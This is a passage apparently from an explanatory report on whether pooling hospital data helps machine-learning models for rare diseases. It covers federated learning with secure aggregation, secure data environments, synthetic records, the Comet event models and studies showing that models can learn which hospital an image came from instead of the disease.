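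Now suppose the two hospitals first agree privately on a random number, say 5,230. The first adds it and sends 7,030, and the second subtracts it and sends −4,930. The coordinator still gets 2,100 when it adds them, but it can't work out either hospital's original value from the numbers it receives. With more hospitals, every pair agrees on its own random numbers, one for each weight in the model. The actual method also uses arithmetic that wraps around within a fixed range, like the hours on a clock, so that each masked value looks completely random.

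If a hospital loses its connection partway through, the other hospitals' masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each participant split its secret keys into pieces in advance and give the pieces to the others. If a participant drops out, the rest can supply enough pieces for the coordinator to remove the leftover masks. But a coordinator could pretend that a hospital had dropped out and then unmask its update. To prevent this, each participant adds another random number of its own, and the others will help remove either that participant's shared masks or the extra number, but never both. The method works even if up to a third of participants drop out.

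Masking adds modest overhead for hospitals. With 1,024 participants and a model of about a million weights, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that the coordinator's work grows with the square of the number of participants. This is a burden with thousands of phones, but forty hospitals form only 780 pairs.

Secure aggregation could not have solved the Swedish problem, because with two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the total and see exactly what the other sent. With forty hospitals, each learns only the sum of the other 39 contributions, unless several hospitals cooperate. But if the weight for the invented disease changes in the total, the coordinator still learns that at least one of the forty has a patient with it. Hospitals can add random noise to their updates to achieve differential privacy, which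 limits how much any one record can change the result but usually makes the model less accurate.

### A test on rare genetic syndromes

Many genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face, and the tool GestaltMatcher helps doctors recognise them from photographs. Its network turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, so that patients with the same syndrome get similar lists. The tool suggests a diagnosis by finding the patients in a reference collection whose lists are most similar.

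*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (Ünal, Baykara and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether hospitals could train this network without putting their photographs in one database. The German team divided the existing central collection among 4, 8 or 16 simulated hospitals, all on one server. They trained the network on 204 syndromes with at least seven images each. Only 11 of these syndromes had more than 100 images. They used syndromes with fewer than seven images only for testing.

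The team divided the patients in two ways. In the even split, each hospital had training images for nearly every syndrome. In the other, no two hospitals had a syndrome in common, as might happen if an inherited disorder were concentrated in one region. The table gives the results for eight hospitals that averaged their models after every pass through the data. Each cell shows how often the correct syndrome was the first suggestion and how often it was among the first 30.

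| Patients tested | Syndromes in the reference collection | Even split | No syndromes in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndromes with 7 or more images | The same group | 50.2% / 88.0% | 48.1% / 86.2% |
| Syndromes with fewer than 7 images | The same group | 37.3% / 74.7% | 35.8% / 72.7% |
| Syndromes with fewer than 7 images | All syndromes | 23.6% / 57.6% | 22.6% / 55.4% |

Dividing the syndromes completely between hospitals lowered scores by only one or two points in most rows. Increasing the number of hospitals from 4 to 16 also made little difference, lowering scores by at most 2.2 points. Averaging frequently mattered more. When the eight hospitals trained separately for all 50 passes and averaged only once, the share of better-documented syndromes ranked first fell from 50.2 to 37.4 per cent.

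Ünal and colleagues report that federated training kept at least 90 per cent of the performance of central training in every setting. The loss could still be noticeable, since a federated score of 50.2 per cent could correspond to a central score as high as 55.8 per cent. The weakest results were for scarce syndromes mixed in with all the others. Central training also did poorly there, so the shortage of patients probably matters more in that setting than the training method.

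The team did not train the network at any single hospital, so the results don't show how much each hospital would gain by joining. The results also don't reflect most of the difficulties of a real federation, because every photograph came from one curated collection and was prepared the same way.

The study was more careful about privacy than many. The hospitals masked their models so that the coordinator could not see even the average. The team also trained another network to turn the lists of 512 numbers back into faces, and some of the results closely resembled the original photographs. Even a poor reconstruction could identify a patient with very unusual features. In the team's design, hospitals therefore mask the lists before the coordinator compares them, but they send the diagnoses unmasked. For a syndrome with only two or three known patients in a country, the diagnosis and the name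 of the hospital might identify someone.

### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

In a secure data environment, records usually move once, from hospitals into a controlled system, but researchers never receive their own copy. *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) commits the government to making such environments the default route to NHS data for research in England. Denholm (2025), in *The rise of new English Secure Data Environments*, contrasts them with the older practice of distributing data to researchers, which the NHS will no longer allow without patients' consent.

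The environments follow the Five Safes principles. As NHS England's *Security and privacy* defines them, the people who use the data have training and authorisation (safe people), the data's owners have approved the project as serving the public good (safe projects), and the system prevents inappropriate access or misuse (safe settings). Staff treat the data to protect confidentiality (safe data) and check that any summarised results taken out of the environment protect privacy (safe outputs).

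Researchers can log in to NHS England's *Secure data environment service* to analyse pseudonymised records of individual patients, using standard tools for statistics, programming and machine learning. They can see only the records relevant to their project and cannot take them away. NHS England says they must submit every output for checking before they can download or share it.

Checking a table is fairly simple. If it shows that three patients at one hospital had a certain disease, the checker can see the 3 and remove it. OpenSAFELY is an English platform for analysing NHS records, and its *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only combined results to leave the platform, with small numbers suppressed.

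A trained model may contain millions of weights, none belonging to a particular patient, and a checker can't tell by reading them whether they retain details of someone's record. Some models contain patients' data outright. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar earlier ones, so it has to keep the earlier patients' data. GestaltMatcher works in much the same way and needs its reference collection to make a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for output checkers, points out that the environment also has no control over who uses a model, or how, once it has left.

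Checkers therefore have to estimate the risk that a model contains individual records. HIC, which runs a research environment in Scotland, says in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* that its staff do this because they can't look for definite proof as they would in a table, and that they want to discuss the risk with researchers at the start of a project. Under HIC's *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, researchers may have to describe their variables and datasets in a questionnaire, and staff attack the finished model to see what it reveals. This takes much longer than checking a table. In England, NENC SDE's *SDE disclosure control and output checking policy*, for the North East and North Cumbria, requires models and code to be safe outputs, as it does tables and charts.

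Some environments limit the methods researchers may use. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted methods policy* allows most established statistical methods, and its decisions depend on factors including the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking the output, the privacy risk, and support from patients and GPs. Complex models do badly on several of these. Denholm described machine learning in England's environments as in its "early days", with shortages of computing power and skills as well as difficulty checking outputs.

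Access controls are much weaker without limits on what data users can take out of the system. In 2026, de-identified data on participants in UK Biobank, a large British collection of volunteers' health information, appeared for sale on a consumer website. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) found that someone had removed the data from its cloud research platform, in breach of the agreement with the researchers and their institutions. UK Biobank plans to prevent downloads of individual participants' data and to build an "airlock" that would hold outputs for checking before release.

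### Synthetic records

Synthetic records are artificial records that resemble real ones. Developers can write them from rules, draw them from statistical models, or train a neural network to generate them. They are most useful at the beginning of a project, when developers need to know the structure of the data but not its contents.

The Munich children's hospital used artificial patients in this way for a 36-hour programming competition. About 30 participants had to build models that separated sick from healthy patients and predicted the first letter of a patient's ICD code. Süwer and colleagues gave them a copy of the hospital's database structure filled with 100 artificial patients. The diagnoses and laboratory results came from a public American dataset, while the links between patients and genes were random. A model trained on those links would have learned nothing about disease, but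 hospital staff could train the participants' models on the real database because it had the same structure.

It is much harder to use synthetic records in place of patients with a rare disease. A generator can only reproduce patterns in its training data. If none of a hospital's 20 patients has the rash that affects 1 patient in 20, none of 10,000 synthetic patients is likely to have it either, unless a developer adds it from a textbook. *Synthetic data generation* (2025), which generally favors the method, describes a study that trained two kinds of generator on the genomes of 2,504 people. One of them failed to reproduce any variation in about half of the rare genetic variants. In one of the article's most impressive examples, researchers generated three times as many synthetic patients with bone-marrow disorders as there were real ones, but they started with 944 real patients, more than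 all forty hospitals in the invented example would have.

The article also suggests that synthetic data can be shared freely because it contains no real personal information, but elsewhere it warns that careless generation could make patients identifiable. The warning is the better guide for rare diseases, because a generator trained on 20 people may produce near-copies of some of them. Tests on synthetic patients alone also show only that a model can recognise what the generator produces.

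### Adapting a model trained elsewhere

A hospital can also take a model that someone else has trained on other data, such as general medical images or the records of a large hospital, and adapt it using its own patients' records. The model already recognises common patterns, so it needs far fewer local cases than one trained from scratch. The hospital does not have to share its records or any model updates calculated from them.

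GestaltMatcher's network was trained only on syndromes with at least seven images, yet it ranked the correct syndrome first for 37 per cent of patients whose syndromes had fewer images, when choosing only among those syndromes. A new hospital can adopt the trained network and add its patients to the reference collection without retraining. But the tool can only suggest a syndrome if the collection already contains a real patient who has it.

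Adapting the network itself is less promising with so few images. Ünal and colleagues note that institutions that adjust GestaltMatcher using only their own data often get a worse model than the shared one. Hospitals could instead adapt a model jointly, keeping most of its weights fixed and exchanging updates to a small added set. They would send far less data this way, but the attacks in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* target these small updates.

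The hospital has to divide its 20 patients between adapting the model and testing it, however good the original model is. If it tests the model on 10 patients and the model detects the condition in 8, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 44 to 97 per cent.

### What federation costs in practice

Federated learning avoids a central pool of records, but it repeats much of the work at every site. Each hospital must translate its records into the common format and keep the translation up to date. The hospitals must also agree on the model's possible answers before training starts. In the GestaltMatcher design, they first count the different syndromes they have between them, because the network at every hospital needs one output for each syndrome, including those that hospital has never seen.

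Every site also needs computers that can train the model and staff who can keep them running. In the usual design, each round waits for the slowest hospital. Network connections are less of a problem for hospitals than for phones, where McMahan and colleagues found that communication was the main constraint. A model with a billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes, so sending it to and from 40 hospitals in each of 50 rounds would transfer about 16 terabytes, or 400 gigabytes per hospital.

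Separate approvals may take longer than the training. Even the German studies, in which hospitals exchanged only counts, took more than a year. The Swedish case showed that model updates are harder than counts for a hospital's lawyers and security staff to assess. Ünal and colleagues add that a federation may need to vet each new hospital and the quality of its data.

Debugging a federated model is difficult because developers can't look at the data. Suppose one hospital records creatinine in a different unit from the others. If the records were pooled, a chart of the results would show two clusters, and someone could fix the problem quickly. In a federation, training continues, but that hospital sends back odd weights and the averaged model gets a little worse. Secure aggregation makes the error harder to trace because it hides which hospital sent the odd weights.

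Developers can catch some of these errors by running the program on synthetic records first and by asking each hospital for summary statistics, such as the average value of each test. They can also ask each hospital to score the shared model on its own patients. But for a rare disease, each hospital has too few test patients for developers to tell whether a poor score comes from a unit error or from chance, and they can't open the records to check.

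## How much do rare cases gain from pooled data?

Pooled data can help both train and test a model for a rare condition. The gain in testing is easier to calculate because it depends mostly on the number of patients.

Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of people with the invented disease. If one hospital tested the model on all 20 of its patients, the margin of error, calculated as in the enzyme example, would be about 18 percentage points, so the true figure could be from about 62 to 98 per cent. With 800 patients from forty hospitals, the margin would be about 3 points.

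Comparing two models takes even more patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a model which finds 80 per cent of cases is better than one which finds 70 per cent, developers would need to test each model on about 290 patients, or the patients of about fifteen hospitals. They would need fewer if they tested both models on the same patients.

One hospital can measure false alarms quite well because it has a million people without the disease. If the model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, the hospital gets about 1,000 false alarms and 16 correct ones, so only 1.6 per cent of the alarms are right.

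The model above would have a high ROC-AUC because it ranks most patients with the condition above nearly everyone else. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's PR-AUC would be very low, because that score combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC about equal to the share of people with the condition, so for a rare condition even a PR-AUC of 0.05 can be far better than chance.

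### Two centres and 24 test images

*Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) measured what one hospital would gain by joining a federation, which Ünal and colleagues' test on facial photographs did not. The study covered collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare inherited diseases that weaken the muscles.

The data were 331 microscope images from 90 patients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 300 and University College London (UCL) had 31. Each image shows the collagen that a person's skin cells produce in the laboratory. The two centres used federated averaging to train the model to sort the images into four groups: healthy, and three kinds of genetic fault that are hard to tell apart by eye. Such a tool could help doctors interpret a genetic variant whose effect is unknown.

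Brull and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). F1 is low if either measure is low. If a model labels 10 images as one kind of fault and 8 of the labels are right, its precision is 0.8. If there were 12 images of that fault in total, its recall is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.67 ÷ (0.8 + 0.67), or 0.73. Brull and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the four groups and averaged the results.

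The shared model scored 0.82, compared with 0.75 for a model trained only at NIH and 0.58 for one trained only at UCL. (The abstract gives the lowest score as 0.57, which matches the UCL model's accuracy rather than its F1.)

The test set had only 24 images, so these differences are less impressive than they look. On average the shared model classified about 20 images correctly, the NIH model 18 and the UCL model 14. For 20 correct answers out of 24, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 95 per cent, which includes the NIH model's 75 per cent. Brull and colleagues report a spread of only about 3 points, but they got it by training each model ten times and testing it on the same 24 images, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with different images. Experts also hand-picked ten of the 24 images.

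The gain for UCL is more convincing. Its own model was trained on only 27 images, and 20 of the 24 test images came from NIH, which used different microscopes. Joining gave UCL the benefit of 280 more images, but gave NIH the benefit of only 27. Brull and colleagues report that the shared model's results were very similar to those of NIH's own model.

The study also shows that results from a single site may not hold elsewhere. Another team's earlier model, developed with images from one institution, had an F1 of 0.95 there on the simpler task of separating patients from healthy people. On the NIH images, its F1 was 0.69. Some of Brull's co-authors work for Sherpa.ai, whose federated-learning platform the centres used.

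### Larger studies of rare cancers

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early federation for a rare cancer, which trained a model at 71 sites to outline glioblastoma on brain scans. Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain tumour, but *OpenFL* explains that it still counts as a rare disease because few people develop it. The federation had scans from 6,314 patients, an average of about 89 per site. Compared with those of a model trained on public scans, the federated model's outlines were 33 per cent better for the part of the tumour that surgeons target and 23 per cent better for the whole tumour.

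Those figures show that the extra data helped, but not how much any one hospital gained over a model trained on its own patients. The federation was later also used for testing. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes a competition to compare algorithms across hospitals, held partly because models often perform poorly at hospitals with different scanners and patients.

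*An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2026) compared shared models with a single centre's for anal cancer, which makes up about 0.3 per cent of cancer cases. The researchers trained the shared models on 1,428 patients at 14 centres in Europe and Australia. The models estimate how much each factor, such as age or tumour size, raises or lowers the rate at which patients die or relapse. The researchers also trained the same kind of model on 210 patients from one of the centres, and tested both on 277 patients at two centres that had taken no part in the training.

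The score here is the C-index. Among pairs of patients in which one died or relapsed before the other, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who did so first. As with ROC-AUC, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Cases among the 1,428 training patients | Cases among the 277 test patients | C-index, one centre | C-index, 14 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
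| Death | 286 | 44 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Cancer returns at or near the original site | 214 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Cancer spreads to distant parts of the body | 163 | 30 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The least common outcome, distant spread, gained the most. This makes sense because a centre with 210 patients can expect only about 24 such cases, and the model has to estimate ten effects from them. With 163 cases, the estimates are much steadier.

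The size of the gain is uncertain, because only 30 of the test patients had distant spread and the team used only one centre for the comparison. The 14-centre scores may also be slightly too high. When the team tested on each centre in turn after training on the other 13, the average C-indices were 0.67, 0.69 and 0.66. Even so, this is much better evidence than the collagen VI study, because there were more than ten times as many test cases and they came from hospitals outside the federation.

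Pooling data from 14 centres still did not give a precise estimate for every treatment. Patients who received the standard chemotherapy, based on the drug mitomycin, had a death rate 0.35 times that of similar patients who had no chemotherapy (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.53). The estimate for treatment based on another drug, cisplatin, was similar at 0.32, but only 15 patients had received it, so the interval ran from 0.11 to 0.92. Adding more centres would narrow that interval only if some of them used cisplatin.

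The Cancer AI Alliance is a much larger project, but it has produced few results for rare cancers so far. Four American cancer centres launched it in 2024 to train models by federated learning on de-identified records. *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported eight initial projects with data from more than 1 million patients. In March 2026, researchers were still testing the platform with these projects, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four centres.

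Fred Hutch leads two of the Cancer AI Alliance's projects, and both concern common problems. One aims to predict which patients need early radiation because cancer has spread to their bones, as it does in up to half of patients with metastatic cancer. The other uses records of about 30,000 people with the most common type of lung cancer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) mentions rare cancers among the topics the alliance's leaders hoped to take on within a year. Fred Hutch's account gives no accuracy figures for any model.

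### Diagnoses from shared genetic data

Shared data can also help patients with rare diseases without any model. Solve-RD, an EU-funded project, collects genetic data from people with a suspected rare disease whose genetic tests found no cause. Geneticists keep discovering variants that cause disease, so an old test result may contain a cause that nobody could have recognised at the time.

*Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes one round of reanalysis. Hospitals sent raw genetic data to a shared platform, along with each patient's symptoms and family tree in a standard format. A program searched 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease, and found an average of 1.45 per case. Experts reviewed these in bulk, and then whoever had submitted each case assessed its variants individually. This process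 solved 120 cases, or 2.7 per cent.

*Solve-RD* (2021) reported 255 diagnoses from an initial analysis of 8,393 datasets. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reported that by 2026 the Solve-RD project held data on more than 23,000 people, and that reanalysis of the first 6,004 families had led to diagnoses for more than 500 patients. Of the 3,788 families with neurological or neuromuscular diseases, 441 (11.6 per cent) received a diagnosis. Local experts working separately diagnosed another 103.

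These results are more solid than a difference in accuracy between two models, because experts checked each one and each gave a family an answer. It is less clear how much pooling contributed. A hospital could have found variants already known to cause disease by repeating the analysis itself, but few hospitals do this routinely because of the cost and effort. The project let hospitals share the work, since one program and one panel of experts could cover everyone's cases.

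Pooling patients matters more directly for diseases whose cause is unknown. If one patient has a damaged gene that nobody has linked to a disease, the damage may be unrelated to their symptoms. A second, unrelated patient with the same damaged gene and the same unusual symptoms makes coincidence much less likely. For a very rare disease, that second patient may well live in another country.

### A model trained on a national-scale pool

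Cosmos is a central pool of de-identified records from health systems that use software from the American company Epic Systems. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used the Cosmos records of 118 million adults, containing 115 billion medical events, to build a family of models called Comet. They trained the models on 90 per cent of the patients and kept the rest for testing.

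Comet works much like a language model, but with medical events in place of words. The team turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and the time between them, and the model learned to predict the next code. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, it generates many possible futures and counts how many include the event. If a heart attack appears in 3 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 5 per cent.

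Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks and, for comparison, trained separate models for individual tasks on up to 5 million patient histories each. The largest Comet model matched or beat these specialised models on most tasks. The specialised models were also trained on Cosmos data, so the comparison shows the value of Comet's method, not what a hospital gains by joining Cosmos.

Waxler and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion weights, to find out how best to use computing power. For each of four amounts of computing power, they looked for the combination of model size and amount of data that gave the lowest prediction error. The best model size grew roughly as computing power to the power 0.52, and the best amount of data as computing power to the power 0.51. With four times the computing power, the best model is therefore about twice as large and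 trained on about twice as much data. Models with lower prediction error in training also tended to score better on the medical tasks.

Waxler and colleagues put the best ratio for models of this kind at about 1,000 tokens, or units of data, for each weight. A diagnosis takes up to three tokens, and the average patient's record has 1,278. A hospital with a million patients would have about 1.3 billion tokens, enough for a model with about 1.3 million weights if training went through the records once. Such a model would be smaller than any the team tried. Forty such hospitals could support a model with about 50 million weights, close to the smallest of the three Comet models.

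Comparing the three Comet models does not isolate the effect of adding patients. The training records contain about 136 billion tokens. The largest model processed 1.7 trillion, so it must have gone through the records about twelve times. The smallest processed 90 billion and had one-sixteenth as many weights. The largest model's better scores therefore reflect its size and extra training computation as well as any extra patients.

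### New diagnoses of common diseases

Six of the tasks are the most relevant to uncommon outcomes. In each, the models had to predict whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of a certain disease within two years, which happened to fewer than 1.5 per cent of patients. To make the tests more precise, Waxler and colleagues raised the number of positive cases in each to at least 500, then weighted the results to reflect their true share.

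| First diagnosis within two years | Share of patients | ROC-AUC, best specialised model | ROC-AUC, largest Comet | PR-AUC, best specialised model | PR-AUC, largest Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | 1.1% | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| Heart failure | 1.3% | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| Dementia | 0.6% | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| Asthma | 0.8% | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
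| Alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

Comet had the higher PR-AUC on all six tasks but the higher ROC-AUC on only one. The patients Comet ranked as most at risk included more true cases, but it was worse at ranking everyone else. For a hospital that can offer extra checks to only a few patients, the top of the list matters most. The PR-AUCs are still low, although the 0.072 for alcohol use disorder is more than 20 times the score expected from random guessing.

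The small number of simulations may explain Comet's lower ROC-AUCs. With 60 simulated futures, the lowest risk Comet can report above zero is 1 in 60. A patient whose true risk is 1 in 1,000 has a 94 per cent chance of getting an estimate of zero, the same as someone at no risk. Waxler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need more simulations, and Comet's scores rose when they added them. The invented disease, which affects 1 person in 50,000, would almost never appear in any of the 60 futures.

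All six diseases are common, so the results show that Comet can find uncommon events in large populations. They say little about rare diseases.

### Rare diseases in the same pool

Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, affects roughly 100,000 Americans, few enough to count as rare under US law. The task was to predict which patients would need hospital or urgent care within two years for a sickle cell crisis, in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels. The largest Comet model had a ROC-AUC of 0.913, against 0.886 for the best specialised model, and a PR-AUC of 0.844 against 0.801.

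The test used 1,933 patients, everyone who met the criteria among the 11.8 million set aside for testing. Few hospitals could assemble that many such patients, so the pool made a fairly precise test possible. But crises were not rare in this group, since about a third of the patients had one. Doctors also already knew that these patients had the disease, so the result does not show that Comet could help diagnose it.

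Waxler and colleagues also tested diagnosis, asking how well Comet could tell apart nine diseases of the joints, muscles and connective tissue, some of them rare, at the start of the visit when a doctor first recorded the diagnosis. The largest model's ROC-AUC was 0.663 for systemic sclerosis, which hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, and 0.687 for a pair of rare inflammatory muscle diseases. Both scores are modest for a model trained on data from 106 million people. The specialised models did little better than chance, but Waxler and colleagues had trained them on a much broader mix of patients.

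Several of Comet's design choices also make it less useful for rare diseases. The training data include only people who were adults in 2012, but many rare diseases begin in childhood. The model uses the 1,000 most common numerical laboratory tests, which cover more than 99 per cent of results but probably leave out many specialised tests for rare diseases. It identifies diseases by ICD codes, which often put many rare diseases under one heading, and it does not use doctors' notes, images or genetic results. Comet could predict the invented disease only if it had its own ICD code, in which case the 118 million records would include about 2,400 people with it.

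Waxler and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not test specific subpopulations. An appendix plots ROC-AUC by demographic group, but for only five of the 78 tasks. An average over all patients could hide poor results for a small group, such as people with a rare disease who also develop one of the common diseases.

In March 2026, Epic (2026) described a family of models called Curiosity, which appears to continue this work. These models also simulate patients' futures using Cosmos data. Epic says it trained them on records from more than 300 million patients, which is the size of the whole pool in the Comet paper, where the team used only 118 million patients.

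### Borrowing from similar conditions

A hospital can also make up for having few patients with one condition by using data from its patients with other conditions. In *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in intensive care with a method called KnowRare. They used eICU, which has records from 208 American hospitals, and an earlier version of the Boston hospital's MIMIC records. They counted a condition as rare if it affected fewer than 1 in 2,000 patients in the dataset, so their rare conditions include some, such as fungal infections, that are not rare diseases in the usual sense.

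KnowRare first trains a network on patients with any condition to predict their next set of measurements. It then finds the conditions most similar to the rare one, based on which diagnoses occur together, how patients' measurements compare and which drugs they receive. Finally, it trains the network on patients who have either the rare condition or one of the similar ones. In this step it also trains a second network to tell the two groups apart, and trains the first to make that difficult, so that the first relies on patterns both groups share.

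The table gives the PR-AUC for the ten least common conditions that met the team's criteria. The first two columns of scores are for a standard neural network for sequences of measurements.

| Prediction | Hospitals | Trained only on rare conditions | Trained on all conditions | KnowRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days of discharge | 1 | 0.339 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 0.370 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
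| Death in intensive care | 208 | 0.427 | 0.569 | 0.709 |
| Remaining length of stay | 208 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Which of 25 acute conditions are present | 208 | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.244 |

At the single hospital, adding patients with other conditions roughly doubled the scores. This somewhat weakens the case for pooling data between hospitals, because the hospital got that gain from records it already had. KnowRare raised the scores by only about another 0.02, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

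In the 208-hospital data, using every condition improved predictions of death but made almost no difference to the other two tasks. KnowRare usually did best when it used only the most similar 10 to 20 per cent of conditions, and for length of stay it did best with 1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that less similar patients add noise. The two datasets had different tasks, so the results can't show whether 208 hospitals were better than one.

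Some of KnowRare's advantage is also doubtful. For deaths in intensive care, another network trained on all conditions had a slightly higher ROC-AUC, 0.770 against 0.757. For length of stay, KnowRare's ROC-AUC was 0.509, almost exactly chance. The smallest conditions would have had only about two test patients each, because a condition needed just ten patients to be included and the team kept 17 per cent of patients for testing.

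### Common diseases

Pooling improves precision much less for common diseases. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1 person in 20, a hospital with 50,000 patients with the disease could measure a detection rate of 80 per cent to within about a third of a percentage point. Pooling data from forty such hospitals would reduce the margin to about a twentieth of a point, an improvement too small to change how doctors treat patients.

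A study of colorectal cancer, the third most common cancer worldwide, found that a model shared between countries brought little gain in accuracy. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery. On Danish patients, the shared model had a ROC-AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.806 for Denmark's own model. On Norwegian patients, it had 0.791, compared with 0.802 for Norway's own model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

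The Norwegian model scored only 0.784 on Danish patients, lower than the shared model, but the Danish model did as well as the shared one on Norwegian patients. For common diseases, the main benefit of pooling may therefore be a model that works in more places, though that benefit depends on whose data a hospital starts with.

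## When does another hospital's data fail to help?

Another hospital's records can fail to improve a model, or even make it worse, if the two hospitals differ in ways that affect the prediction. Even when a common data model gives a creatinine result the same meaning everywhere, hospitals may order the test for different kinds of patients.

### How hospitals differ in a shared format

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used intensive-care records from three American health systems, all in the CLIF format. African Americans made up 55 per cent of patients at the University of Chicago, 12 per cent at Northwestern Medicine and 7 per cent at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The average patient's first 24 hours produced 652 coded entries at the University of Chicago and 355 at Beth Israel Deaconess. A model trained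 on the Boston records might therefore rate an ordinary University of Chicago patient as unusually sick.

Outcome rates also differ between hospitals. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) compared 12 hospitals in the American intensive-care dataset eICU. At one of them 1.9 per cent of patients died, while at others 5 to 10 per cent did.

Hospitals also record different things. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used data from four American medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work before the laboratory results came back. The laboratories had not tested every bacterium against every drug, so some of the results came from rules instead, from 7 per cent at one centre to 21 per cent at another. One centre's data had no vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, so the team left them out of the joint models, even though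 the other three centres had them.

Even with the same kind of image, a cut-off that works at one hospital may not work at another. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a system that used one fixed cut-off to detect abnormal chest X-rays in five datasets. It correctly classified all the normal X-rays in one dataset but only 57 per cent in another.

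### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 10,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 30 per cent of the first hospital's X-rays, perhaps because most are of patients too ill to leave the ward, and in 2 per cent of the second's. The hospitals' scanners also leave slightly different marks on the images.

In the pooled data, 3,000 of the 3,200 pneumonia cases carry the first scanner's marks, so training raises the weight on those marks. A model that used only those marks would place 94 per cent of the pneumonia cases in its high-risk group, but only 42 per cent of the other images. Its ROC-AUC on the pooled data would be 0.5 + (0.94 − 0.42) ÷ 2, or 0.76. At either hospital alone it would be 0.5, because all of that hospital's images come from one scanner.

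A real model would combine this shortcut with some genuine signs of disease. It would underestimate the risk for pneumonia patients at the second hospital and overestimate it for healthy patients at the first. If a third hospital with little pneumonia used the same type of scanner as the first, the model would produce many false alarms there.

Rare diseases are especially prone to this problem because doctors refer patients to specialist centres. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 patients at a centre have a rare disease, compared with 5 of 900 at a large hospital. A model that recognised only which site a patient came from would have a ROC-AUC of 0.92 across both sites without learning anything about the disease.

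In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported that 34.2 per cent of the X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with a ROC-AUC of 0.861. The table shows how the team's trained models scored, including on an outside test set from Indiana University.

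| Training data | Both hospitals' test images together | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931, but most of the large apparent gain from pooling came from telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, the pooled model did about as well as that hospital's own model, and slightly worse at the NIH. It did have the highest score in Indiana, so pooling may have helped at a hospital outside the pool, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95 per cent interval for its score ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

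To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues then drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on their test images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the model scored 0.899 on their test images but 0.641 on Indiana's.

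Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Networks can also distinguish departments within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of portable scanner and had different pneumonia rates, and a network told their images apart every time.

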